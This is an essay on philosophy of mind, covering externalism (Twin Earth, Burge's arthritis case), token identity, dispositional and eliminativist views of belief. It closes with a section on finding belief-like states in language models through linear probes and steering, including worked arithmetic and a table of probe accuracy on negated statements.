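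Putnam thinks that Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ, though neither man could tell the two liquids apart. They are in the same narrow psychological state, so that state does not determine what their words apply to.

This conclusion about words seems to hold for beliefs too. Suppose somebody secretly brings a glass of XYZ to Earth. Oscar looks at it and thinks "That's water", and he is wrong. When Twin Oscar thinks the same words about a glass of XYZ on Twin Earth, he is right. So the two men have different beliefs. Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar believes that XYZ is wet, though he would express his belief by saying "Water is wet".

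Human bodies are mostly water, so strictly the two men could not be exact duplicates, but the same story could be told about a metal that people use only for saucepans. A better objection is that "water" may apply to anything enough like H₂O to drink and swim in. XYZ would then be a kind of water, and the two men would share a belief. Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), admits that Putnam's single example may not be enough to exclude this. He accepts Putnam's conclusion on the more general ground that thoughts get connected to things through causal interactions. If the sight of the moon, and nothing else, makes someone hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". Without such connections, he thinks, nobody could find out what anybody else means.

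### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a single patient in two different communities, and proceeds in three steps.

He first describes a man with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The man correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

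Burge then asks us to suppose that the man's life had been physically the same up to the moment he spoke to his doctor. He has the same diseases, brain events, pains and mental images, and he hears and says the same words. But in this imagined community, doctors and other informed people also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh.

Finally, Burge argues that the man in the imagined situation does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, the man knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He uses the same words to express a different belief, which is true.

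Many people only half understand the words they use, so if Burge is right, many beliefs depend on how other people speak. Davidson is not convinced. He once thought that arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend had both said "Carl has arthritis". Burge would say that they expressed the same belief. But anyone who reported Davidson's belief to Carl's doctor would need to add that Davidson had an odd idea of arthritis, and Davidson takes this to show that the simple report was not quite right. Burge can answer that the report was true but misleading. The reaction of Burge's patient gives this view some support, since he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis and does not protest that he meant something else.

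### Why type identity fails and materialism does not

Let B be any state that Oscar's brain is in. We can then argue as follows:

1. Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar does not.
2. Both their brains are in B.
3. If believing that water is wet were the same thing as being in B, Twin Oscar would believe that water is wet.
4. So believing that water is wet is not the same thing as being in B.

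The argument about Macbeth's dagger had the same form, but it relied on the fact that nobody can see a dagger that isn't there. Belief has no such requirement, since people can believe things that are false. An identity theorist could also reply that the presence of the dagger made no difference to Macbeth's mind. This reply is harder to make about the two Oscars, because they differ in *what* they believe, not merely in whether their beliefs are true.

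Restricting the identity to one species does not help either, nor does identifying the belief with a long disjunction of brain states. Those replies were designed for the octopus, which may share a mental state with Maria without sharing a brain state. The two Oscars share every brain state but differ in a mental state, so Twin Oscar satisfies any disjunction of brain states that Oscar does.

Materialists can accept all this if they do not insist that beliefs are kinds of *brain* state. H₂O and XYZ are physical, and materialists think the doctors who use the word "arthritis" are physical too. *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* (Leclerc, 2005) reports Jaegwon Kim's suggestion that the physical basis of such a belief should include the relevant parts of the environment. The belief that water is wet might then be a kind of physical condition involving both a brain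 and the liquid the thinker grew up with.

A dualist who thinks that beliefs are states of the soul alone has the same problem as the identity theorist. Burge's patient has the same sensations in both communities, so we can suppose that his soul, considered by itself, is the same in both. If his beliefs still differ, his soul alone does not determine them either.

### What the twins share

If Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty, each will reach for the glass in front of him for what looks like the same reason. Some philosophers conclude that their beliefs share a **narrow content**, which depends only on what is inside them, and also have a **wide content**, which depends on their surroundings. According to Davidson, Jerry Fodor argued for this reason that psychologists should study only inner states.

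It is difficult to say what the narrow content is. We might try "the clear liquid in lakes is wet", but "lake" and "liquid" may not mean the same on both planets, since Burge's argument may apply to those words as well. Another proposal is to compare the two men's beliefs with the sentence "I am hungry". When Oscar and Twin Oscar say it, each speaks about himself, but both follow the rule that "I" refers to the speaker. The narrow content of "water is wet" could similarly be a rule that gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. But such a rule isn't true or false until we add the surroundings, so it is doubtful whether a person could believe it. In *Identity without Supervenience*, Gibbons (1993) doubts that anyone can give an adequate account of narrow content.

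If somebody can define narrow content, an identity theorist could say that the state with that content is a brain state, and perhaps that it is the state psychologists should study. She still could not say that "believes that water is wet" refers to it, because Twin Oscar is in that state and does not believe that water is wet. Davidson illustrates the point with the made-up word "sunnishburn", which means a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. A doctor can diagnose sunnishburn by looking at the skin alone, but "sunburn" still refers to the condition only when the sun caused it.

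### Davidson on sunburn

Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", and the philosopher Andrew Woodfield drew a similar conclusion about thoughts. He argued that no brain state presupposes the existence of anything outside the brain, so no thought about a particular outside object can be a brain state. If he is right, token identity fails along with type identity.

Davidson thinks this is like arguing that his sunburn is not a condition of his skin because he could not be sunburnt if there were no sun. The condition counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, as in the earlier example of the tanning lamp, but it is still in the skin. Davidson adds that states and events don't presuppose anything in themselves, though some descriptions of them do. His grandfather could have existed without him, but could not then have been correctly described as "Davidson's grandfather". In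 the same way, "Oscar's belief that water is wet" could refer to a state of Oscar's brain by mentioning its connection to water.

Leclerc objects that skin is not about anything, while thoughts are relational by nature, and that brain events are only "brute facts". This repeats the claim, which identity theorists deny, that no material state is about anything. He also points out that a person can't recognise a friend she has never met, however we describe her. That is true, but a person also can't be sunburnt without the sun, however we describe her skin. We can't infer from either fact where the recognition or the burn is.

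A more worrying difference between beliefs and sunburn is that Oscar knows he believes that water is wet without testing the liquid in his glass, whereas a doctor who examines only Maria's skin can't tell whether she is sunburnt. If what Oscar believes depends on chemistry he has never heard of, how can he know what he believes? Davidson answers that Oscar doesn't find this out by inspecting an object in his mind, as the doctor inspects the skin. When Oscar is asked what he believes, he says "that water is wet", and the same past dealings with H₂O give both his belief and his answer their content, so the answer must match the belief. This explains why he doesn't misreport his belief, but it also means that he can know what he believes without being able to say how it differs from Twin Oscar's.

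The comparison also makes it harder to explain behaviour by what a belief is about. Maria's shoulder hurts because of the condition of her skin, and it would hurt just as much if a lamp had caused that condition. If Oscar's belief is like this, his arm moves towards the glass because of B, and it would have moved in the same way if B had been about XYZ. The belief's being about *water* seems to make no difference to how his arm moves, even though the belief causes the movement. A defender of Davidson can say that being about water makes a difference to what he is doing, since only Oscar is reaching for water.

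### Anomalous monism

The sunburn comparison shows at most that each thought could be a brain event. Davidson had already argued that it must be a physical event of some kind. His view is called **anomalous monism**, and Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), argues for it roughly like this:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them. For example, a ship's approach causes a man to believe that a ship is approaching.
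2. When one event causes another, there is a strict law, one without exceptions, that covers them under some description.
3. There are no strict laws that describe events in mental terms.
4. So a mental event that causes or results from a physical event must also have a physical description, under which a strict law covers it.
5. So it is a physical event.

Anomalous monism is token identity without type identity. Each thought that interacts with the physical world is a physical event, but "thinking that water is wet" does not correspond to any kind of event that physicists recognise. The view is called "anomalous" because, on this view, there are no strict laws about the mental, and "monism" because mental events are physical.

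Twin Earth appears to support the claim that there are no such laws. If there were a law that everybody in B thinks that water is wet, Twin Oscar would be an exception. The obvious reply is to include the surroundings in the law, so that it covers only people in B who live among H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this reply in its *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*.

Davidson's Swampman is a problem for that revised law. Like Bealer's accidental duplicate, Swampman is a physical replica created by chance, in this case when lightning destroys Davidson and transforms a dead tree. Davidson thinks the replica means nothing by its words because it never learned them. Its present surroundings are the same as Davidson's would have been, so they can't explain the difference. But its past is different, as Davidson says, and a law could mention the past as well. Content that depends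 on surroundings is therefore a good reason to reject laws that link thoughts to brain states alone, but a much weaker reason to reject every strict law about thoughts. Davidson has to rely on his other arguments to reject them all.

### Burge's argument against token identity

Burge thinks that even Davidson's view is mistaken. Let *b* be the event in the patient's brain that an identity theorist would identify with his thought that he has arthritis in his thigh. In Gibbons's reconstruction, which I have shortened here to four lines, Burge argues:

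1. *b* could have occurred in the other community, where the patient has no thought that he has arthritis.
2. A thought could not have had a different content from the one it has.
3. So if *b* were the thought that he has arthritis, it would have had that content in the other community too, and it would not have.
4. So *b* is not that thought.

Anyone who accepts the story about the two communities will find it hard to deny that *b* could have occurred in either. The dispute is therefore about whether the very same thought could have had a different content, which Burge finds very implausible.

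Davidson says he agrees with Burge about this, but he goes on to claim only that two mental events with different contents must be different events. Gibbons explains why that isn't enough for Burge. Even if two tables can't be in the same place at the same time, so that we can tell tables apart by where they are, it doesn't follow that this table couldn't have been in the next room. Similarly, we can tell thoughts apart by who has them, when, and with what content, and leave open whether a given thought could have had a different content.

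Gibbons thinks the same thought could have had a different content. He compares it to a wedding. Customs and laws outside a church help make an event inside it a wedding, but the wedding still starts at noon and takes place in the church. With different customs, the same event would not have been a wedding. In Gibbons's view, the patient's thought is likewise an event in the patient's brain that happens to be about arthritis. In the other community, the thought would have been true rather than false, even though the patient's thigh would have been the same. Gibbons also compares the thought to the sentence "George Bush is the President of the US in 1992", which would have been false if Bush had lost the election or if the words had meant that snow is green.

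Burge anticipates the comparison with sentences in a footnote, where he points out that we can identify a sentence by its spelling, whatever it means, so it could have meant something else. He and the identity theorist disagree about whether we can also identify a thought without mentioning its content, so the comparison can't settle their dispute. Burge is right about that, but his own premise that we can't isn't obvious enough to settle it either, and Gibbons has an independent reason to reject it. If a belief and a desire make Oscar's arm move, and a physical event in his brain is already enough to make it move, the simplest explanation is that the mental cause and the physical cause are the same.

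Appealing to narrow content would not avoid the conflict. Buchanan and Grzankowski observe in *The Essence of the Mental* that a brain state's role inside the head is also contingent. If narrow content depends on that role, the brain state could have had a different narrow content, and an identity theorist must say the same of the thought.

Buchanan and Grzankowski nevertheless agree with Burge that a thought could not have had a different content. They think hardly anyone would accept that a person's belief about Carla could have failed to be about her. One way to respect this is to adopt Richard Boyd's 1980 suggestion that brain states constitute mental states without being identical to them, as clay constitutes a statue. But Buchanan and Grzankowski ask which physical thing the mental state *is* on this view, and they find no satisfactory answer in Boyd.

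Buchanan and Grzankowski's own answer uses what Kit Fine calls qua-objects. If a chair's particles had come together in the same shape by accident, they would not have been a chair, because a chair is something designed for sitting on. So the chair is not simply its particles, although it is in the same place and weighs the same. Buchanan and Grzankowski identify it with the particles *qua* designed for sitting on, an object that has this feature essentially although the particles do not. Oscar's belief would then be a neural state *qua* connected to water in whatever way makes it about water. This object is physical, is located where his brain is, and could not have been about anything else.

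They argue that anyone who believes in essential properties should accept such objects, because accepting only some combinations of essential and accidental properties would be arbitrary. But this commits them to an enormous number of objects in the same place, and many people will find it easier to believe that a thought could have had a different content.

### Which replies keep the belief in the head

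If Putnam and Burge are right, "believes that water is wet" does not refer to a kind of brain state, and none of these replies changes that. Narrow content gives the identity theorist a kind of state that is in the head, but the phrase does not refer to it. Davidson and Gibbons keep the weaker claim that when Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is an event in his brain that we describe by its connection to water. This is enough for token identity, provided that thoughts do not have their contents essentially. Buchanan and Grzankowski do not need that condition, but they place a qua-object in the head rather than the neural state that a scientist would find there.

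I find Davidson's reply the most convincing for thoughts that occur at a particular time, the kind Burge and Gibbons both discuss. Oscar's belief that water is wet is harder to treat this way, because he has it even while he is asleep or thinking about something else. When Maria is sunburnt, there is a patch of skin we can point to and examine. The comparison with sunburn applies to Oscar's belief only if there is some particular condition of his brain for the word "belief" to refer to.

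## Whether "believes" names an inner state at all

Perhaps no particular brain state corresponds to a belief Maria has held since childhood, or perhaps one does but "believes" does not refer to it. In either case, it is a mistake to ask which brain state the belief is.

### Ryle on thin ice

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that many mental terms describe dispositions, as "soluble" does. A lump of sugar on a shelf is soluble although nothing is happening to it. His example was a skater who believes that the ice is thin. The skater keeps near the edge, warns other people, agrees when somebody else says the ice is thin, and imagines falling through. According to Ryle, saying that he believes it means that he is prone to do such things, and does not report a further event behind them. Owens (2014) likewise denies that talk of mental states picks out inner states that fill causal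 roles, and also denies that Ryle was a behaviourist. The skater example supports the claim that Ryle was not a behaviourist, because other people cannot observe the skater imagining an accident.

The fact that people can hide their beliefs isn't a serious objection to defining beliefs by behaviour. A vase packed in a crate is still fragile, though it won't break if someone drops the crate. Similarly, a spy's wish to keep a secret can stop him from showing a belief he still has. It is more of a problem that this explanation mentions the spy's wishes, because that makes the definition circular again. Lewis's way out of the circle treats beliefs as inner states.

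### Why Place accepted identity only for sensations

Place agreed with Ryle about belief but not about sensation. In the introduction to a collection of his papers, Place (1969) explains the difference by distinguishing processes from states. A man can lie still for an hour and be in pain throughout. Pain is a process, and a process involves continuous change. Nothing we can see in the man is changing, so the changes must be inside him. There is no similar argument for belief or knowledge. A man can know that the battle of Salamis took place in 480 BC without thinking about it for a month. We don't have to suppose that anything was going on in him during that month, because part of what we mean by saying he knows it is that he could give the date if asked.

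Place also thought that people know their sensations and their beliefs in different ways. Maria can attend to a pain and report that it is fading, but she can't observe and describe her belief that the bus is late. When she sincerely says "I believe that the bus is late", she asserts that the bus is late, and Place thought this was enough to make her statement about her belief true. Such a statement could be a lie but not a mistake. She can be wrong about her past beliefs, however, like a scholar whose old publications show that he held a different view from the one he remembers.

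This may be right about how Maria knows what she believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is not in her brain. An inner state could cause her to assert that the bus is late even if she can't observe that state.

In his best-known comparison, Place likens a belief to the horsepower of a car. Horsepower belongs to the whole car, or at least the whole engine. It depends on how the engine is built, but it isn't one of the parts, and it makes no sense to ask where under the bonnet it is. Pain is more like the pumping of fuel. A mechanic who knows only that something in the car pumps fuel can sensibly look for the part that does it.

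In 1956, Place wrote that statements about cognition can be analysed into statements about behaviour. By 1967, he thought that reducing beliefs to a list of what a person would do in various situations was as implausible as reducing horsepower to a list of what a car would do. He still thought that beliefs and horsepower were characteristics of the whole system.

In 1969 Place called himself a dualist about mental states, because he thought that brain states cause them and are distinct from them. He didn't mean that beliefs are non-physical. He admitted that he had wavered for years about mental events, such as realising that the bus is late, but he finally compared them to turning on a light. Closing the switch and the light's coming on are two parts of one event, and the first causes the second. Similarly, when Maria realises that the bus is late, a change in her brain causes a change in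 what she is disposed to do.

### Armstrong's reply

Place called Armstrong's extension of the identity theory to belief "heretical", but Armstrong thought that Place was wrong about dispositions. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still brittle. Armstrong argued that something about the glass as it actually is must make it true that it would have broken if struck. He took this to be the way its molecules hold together, and concluded that this structure *is* the glass's brittleness. If he is right, belief can be both a disposition and a state of the brain.

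Place never denied that beliefs depend on the brain. He could reply that the structure of the glass explains its brittleness, and so can't be the brittleness, because nothing explains itself. Armstrong could answer that the structure explains why the glass *breaks*, and that "brittleness" is our name for whatever explains this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Place thought they disagreed more about the nature of dispositions than about the neural basis of belief. Smart suggests there that we can be relaxed about which of them is right.

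The disagreement does matter if we want to know what "believes" refers to, as Place's car example shows. Cylinder size and fuel supply affect both a car's horsepower and its fuel consumption. Suppose that both characteristics depended on exactly the same features of the engine. If each were identical to those features, horsepower would be fuel consumption, which is absurd. A single network of nerve cells might underlie both Maria's belief that the bus is late and her belief that it will be crowded. If no part or feature of the network belongs to one belief and not the other, Armstrong can't identify each belief with the network's condition. His theory works only if different beliefs have different physical bases, and whether they do is an empirical question about brains.

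Smart allows that the brain may represent the world as a map does, rather than as a list of sentences. Beliefs would then be the pieces of information we could extract from the map. The map would still be in the brain, but each belief would no longer be a separate item there. This view also needs a restriction, because a map contains more information than its owner believes. If it shows a triangular park, we can work out that the park's angles add up to 180 degrees, but somebody who has never studied geometry probably doesn't believe this. The obvious restriction is to count only what the person could readily extract and use. That is a fact about what she is disposed to do, so Ryle and Place are at least partly right.

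### Believing in part

Suppose Maria's bus stop moved across the road in spring. She has read the notice, directs visitors to the new stop, and would bet money on where it is. But on most mornings she walks to the old stop and is surprised to find nobody there. Does she believe the stop has moved? Place thought that sincerely asserting something is enough to show that one believes it, so he would have to say yes, but we would say no if we only watched where she walked.

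In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel allows a third answer, because he thinks believing something is just being disposed to do and experience certain things. We associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls a stereotype, much as we associate tigers with stripes. Someone who believes that the stop has moved will typically say so, walk to the new stop, and feel no surprise when the old one is empty. Maria has some of these dispositions and lacks others. On his view, once we have said which she has, there is no further fact about whether she really believes the stop has moved.

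Schwitzgebel's inclusion of experience distinguishes his account from most dispositional theories. Surprise counts because of how it feels as well as how it looks.

We could instead say that Maria does believe the stop has moved, but forgets when she is half awake. This is plausible for Maria but not for every mixed case. A chess teacher may sincerely say that girls play as well as boys, and yet be surprised whenever a girl wins. He hasn't forgotten what he said. An identity theorist could claim that two states of the teacher's brain conflict, one responsible for his words and the other for his surprise. That may well be true, but she would still have to say which state is his belief about girls, and it is hard to see what could settle this.

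Outside the mixed cases, the dispositions usually go together, and this needs explaining too. People who say that a stop has moved, for example, usually also walk to the new one. A single inner state that caused all the dispositions would explain this. Schwitzgebel can allow that such a state often exists, but he does not think that having the belief consists in being in it.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

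Suppose Maria is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She could in principle work out how current will flow through its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the **physical stance**. This would be accurate but impossibly slow. She could instead take the **design stance**, assuming that the machine works as its makers intended and following the steps of its program. Or she could take the **intentional stance**, supposing that the computer knows the rules, sees the position and wants to win, and asking what the best move is. This takes the least work, but it will mislead her if the computer plays badly or breaks down.

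Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that, for Dennett, anything counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational. In an early passage that Stich quotes, Dennett said we can settle this without asking whether the thing really has beliefs. He later held that there is no further question about whether it does. On this view, if treating Maria as a rational person who believes that the bus is late predicts her behaviour well, then she believes it. We don't have to say the same about a stone, because supposing that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already.

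The obvious objection is that these predictions would succeed only by luck if they did not track something real in the head. Fodor thought they track sentences in a language of thought. On his view, the process in the brain is orderly, but we see its effects imperfectly because people are careless and observers make mistakes.

### Dennett on real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, agrees that the predictions track something real, but thinks it can be a pattern in behaviour. He begins with a picture of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot describes the picture completely and takes 900 bits. But if each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, we can describe the picture much more briefly. If a few dots are the wrong colour, we can add a list of exceptions. As exceptions accumulate, the description grows until it is no shorter than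 the original list. Dennett says that a pattern is real if *some* description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

His next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and one rule determines every step. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, and every other cell will be off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and other groups destroy them. One could in principle use such parts to build a machine that computes anything a computer can, including chess moves. By one estimate, such a machine that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

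Somebody who knew only the rule could predict this machine perfectly, but would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. A person who realised that it was playing chess could just look for White's best move. She would have found a description that saves an enormous amount of work, though it reveals nothing hidden, since every cell is in plain view. We save as much work in everyday predictions. We know that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, though we could never trace the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves to his muscles.

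Fodor could accept all this and point out that a chess machine does contain symbols for positions and moves. Dennett therefore needs to show that a real pattern can come from a process of a different shape. He made his first striped pictures with a program that printed perfect stripes and then added errors. For another set, he started with dots that were denser in some places than others, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave all the dots in it the colour that most of them already had. Fairly sharp stripes appeared, although the program never contained perfect ones. The same short description fits both sets of pictures, and it can be sensible to use it even if we know which program produced them.

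Our success in predicting one another could similarly result from many untidy processes in the brain. Evolution and learning favour creatures that act roughly as rational creatures would, just as evolution favours wings that obey the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird has those principles written inside it. This answers the charge that our predictions would succeed only by luck, because they would succeed for a reason even if no separate brain state corresponded to each belief. Dennett claims only that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence, not that it is wrong, and his two sets of pictures support no more than this.

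Dennett thinks beliefs help explain behavior. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and we can best explain the difference by what passers-by take the sign to mean.

But if beliefs are patterns, two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different theories of what Ella believes and wants, and that their predictions are equally good in the long run. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he always expected, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them was right about her state of mind.

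Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) argues that the noise in Dennett's analogy supports a milder conclusion, that a report of a belief only describes what somebody believes and does not specify its content. What Ella believes is richer than any sentence we could use to report it. Two reports can then differ without either being wrong, but this doesn't help much with Brown and Jones, who disagree about whether Ella is suicidal. Most people would think that one of them had misunderstood her, and Dennett may have to deny this, which is a weakness of his view.

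### Churchland on phlogiston

Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. When they came to understand the role of oxygen, they didn't conclude that phlogiston was oxygen. They concluded that there was no such thing. Churchland thinks that "belief" may go the same way. His argument in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* comes to this:

1. Our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory of what causes behaviour.
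2. If such a theory is radically false, its central terms refer to nothing.
3. This theory is radically false.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.

Churchland supports the third line by pointing to what the theory can't explain, such as why we sleep, how we learn, what mental illness is, and how somebody can catch a ball on the run. He also argues that the theory has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and doesn't fit what neuroscientists are discovering. Quine also gave up intentional language to keep physicalism, but he did so because we can't translate it, whereas Churchland does so because he thinks the theory is a bad one.

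A theory can leave many things unexplained and still be true of what it covers. People who say that Maria is waiting because she thinks the bus is coming are not trying to explain sleep. The comparison with phlogiston also depends on a judgement about how wrong a theory has to be before we drop its terms. People were badly wrong about lightning for centuries, but we still say it exists. Lewis holds that mental terms can refer to whatever fits our everyday theory of the mind closely enough.

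Churchland admits that everyday psychology predicts behaviour well, and Dennett quotes him as calling it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". Dennett also quotes his suggestion that a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of a more complicated brain state, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Dennett likes this picture but concludes that beliefs are real, because sentences about them indirectly measure how the brain disposes a person to behave. So the two philosophers largely agree about the brain, but disagree about whether a useful, rough description of it is enough for "belief" to refer.

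Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a much better description. Dennett calls this a hunch. A detailed account of the brain would certainly explain some behaviour we now treat as error, but it might be too cumbersome to use for predicting what Maria will do at the bus stop.

Some critics say that Churchland refutes himself when he asserts that there are no beliefs, because he must either believe what he says or be making meaningless noise. He compares this to an argument that a defender of vital spirit might have made. The vitalist says that if there were no vital spirit, anyone who denied its existence would be dead, and his denial would mean nothing. This is a bad argument because it assumes that vital spirit keeps people alive, which the other side denies. Churchland's critics similarly assume that a statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief.

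This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. But biologists could eventually explain what keeps people alive without mentioning vital spirit, whereas nobody has yet explained in detail what it is to assert something, or to give evidence for it, without mentioning beliefs. Until somebody does, Churchland has to state his case in terms he expects us to abandon.

### The same behaviour with different insides

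Suppose Nora would do what Maria would do in any situation, but has an electronic device in her skull that works quite differently from a brain. When the bus doesn't come, she looks at her watch and complains that it is late.

Place would say that Nora believes the bus is late even if her inner workings differ from other believers', just as two cars with different engines can have the same horsepower. Ryle would probably agree, though he might also want to know whether she ever imagines things as his skater does. If Nora says that she is in pain, Place would have to ask what process is going on in her, because her behaviour alone would not tell him. Dennett would count her as a believer because treating her as rational predicts her behaviour as well as it predicts Maria's. For Schwitzgebel, it matters whether she has experiences, because if she acts surprised but never feels surprised, she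 fits at most part of the profile for the belief.

Armstrong would look for a state of the device that late buses tend to produce and that tends to cause the right behaviour. If there is one, it is her belief, though physically it is unlike Maria's. If the device just looks up a prepared response to every possible sequence of events, like a machine Ned Block described in 1981, there may be no such state. Armstrong would then have reason to say she has no belief. Fodor would also say she has no belief if the device contained no sentences in a language of thought.

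Armstrong or Fodor could therefore change his mind about whether Nora believes anything after looking inside her head, but Dennett should not change his as long as his predictions keep succeeding. The same disagreement affects how much behavioural tests on language models can show. Churchland would say neither Nora nor Maria has beliefs, but he could be wrong about Maria if neuroscientists find states in her brain that come close enough to what we call beliefs.

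## What activation patterns show about belief in language models

Nora's electronic device is imaginary, but real machines now use language much as she does, and they work quite differently from a brain. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that continue a text. Researchers can record every number an LLM computes, change any of them, and run the program again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with Maria's brain. So if somebody says that a model believes that Paris is in France, we can look inside it for a state that the claim might describe.

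*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on them. To find out whether Maria thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would want one.

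### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Suppose we give a model the words "Paris is in". The program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers (sixty in Meta's LLaMA 30b). At each layer, the program computes a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and those of the tokens before it. These new vectors are the model's activation patterns. Because of the way they are computed, the vector for "in" can take up information from "Paris", but not the other way round.

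After the last layer, the program uses the vector for the final token to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "France" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the extended text.

The program computes these vectors using billions of other numbers, called weights. During training, it predicts the next token of existing texts, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations are different for each text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likens something in the weights to what a person believes even while asleep, and activations to what she is actively thinking. If he is right,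 researchers who study activations are looking for something more like a passing judgement than a lasting belief.

Language models may have no beliefs to find. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours creatures that leave offspring, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A language model might likewise predict text better if it distinguished true sentences from false ones. This argument shows that a model could track the truth, but we still have to find out whether any model does.

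### A probe with three numbers

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how a linear probe works. Suppose that at some layer the vector for the last word is (1, 0.5, 0.5) when the model processes "Paris is in France", and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) when it processes "Paris is in Spain". The probe multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficients are 2, −1 and 1, we get:

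> "Paris is in France": (2 × 1) − (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 2
>
> "Paris is in Spain": (2 × −0.5) − (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −1

The probe then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

> *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

This gives about 0.88 for the first sentence and 0.27 for the second. If we count values above 0.5 as "true", the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

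To find good coefficients, researchers run sentences they know to be true or false through the model and record a vector for each. They usually take the vector for a word at or near the end, because it can contain information from nearly the whole sentence. They adjust the coefficients until the probe gives numbers close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones, then test it on new sentences. The probe gets only the vectors, not the words, so if it does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain something that correlates with truth.

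### Steering with the same numbers

A pattern in the activation vectors could correlate with truth without affecting what the model does. Researchers can test for an effect by changing a vector partway through the computation and checking whether the model's behavior changes, which is called steering. They often add the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains.

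Suppose that the average vector is (0.75, 0.25, 0.75) for true sentences and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25) for false ones. The difference is (1, −0.5, 0.5). We can add this once to the vector for "Paris is in Spain":

> (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (1, −0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0, 1)

If we apply the probe again, the sum is 2 and the probe gives 0.88, as it did for "Paris is in France". This result follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about the model. For that, we need to look at what the later layers do with the new vector. If we had asked whether the sentence was true, and the model now answers "true" instead of "false", the change to the vector has affected its answer. We could also add twice the difference, or subtract the difference from the vector for a true sentence. But a large enough change in almost any direction can disturb a model's output, so we should look for the particular effect that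 a change of belief would have.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell claimed they could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. About half were true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and the rest were false ("Rome is the name of a country"). Their probes were small neural networks, more complicated than linear probes. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning about one subject, and the probes did well.

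Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b and an extra set of statements about capital cities. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Statements tested | Last layer | Fourth-last layer | Eighth-last layer |
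|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after training on negated statements about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, after training on negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

In the tests in the third and sixth rows, the probes did little better than guessing, even though the training sentences also included the unnegated versions of the test sentences.

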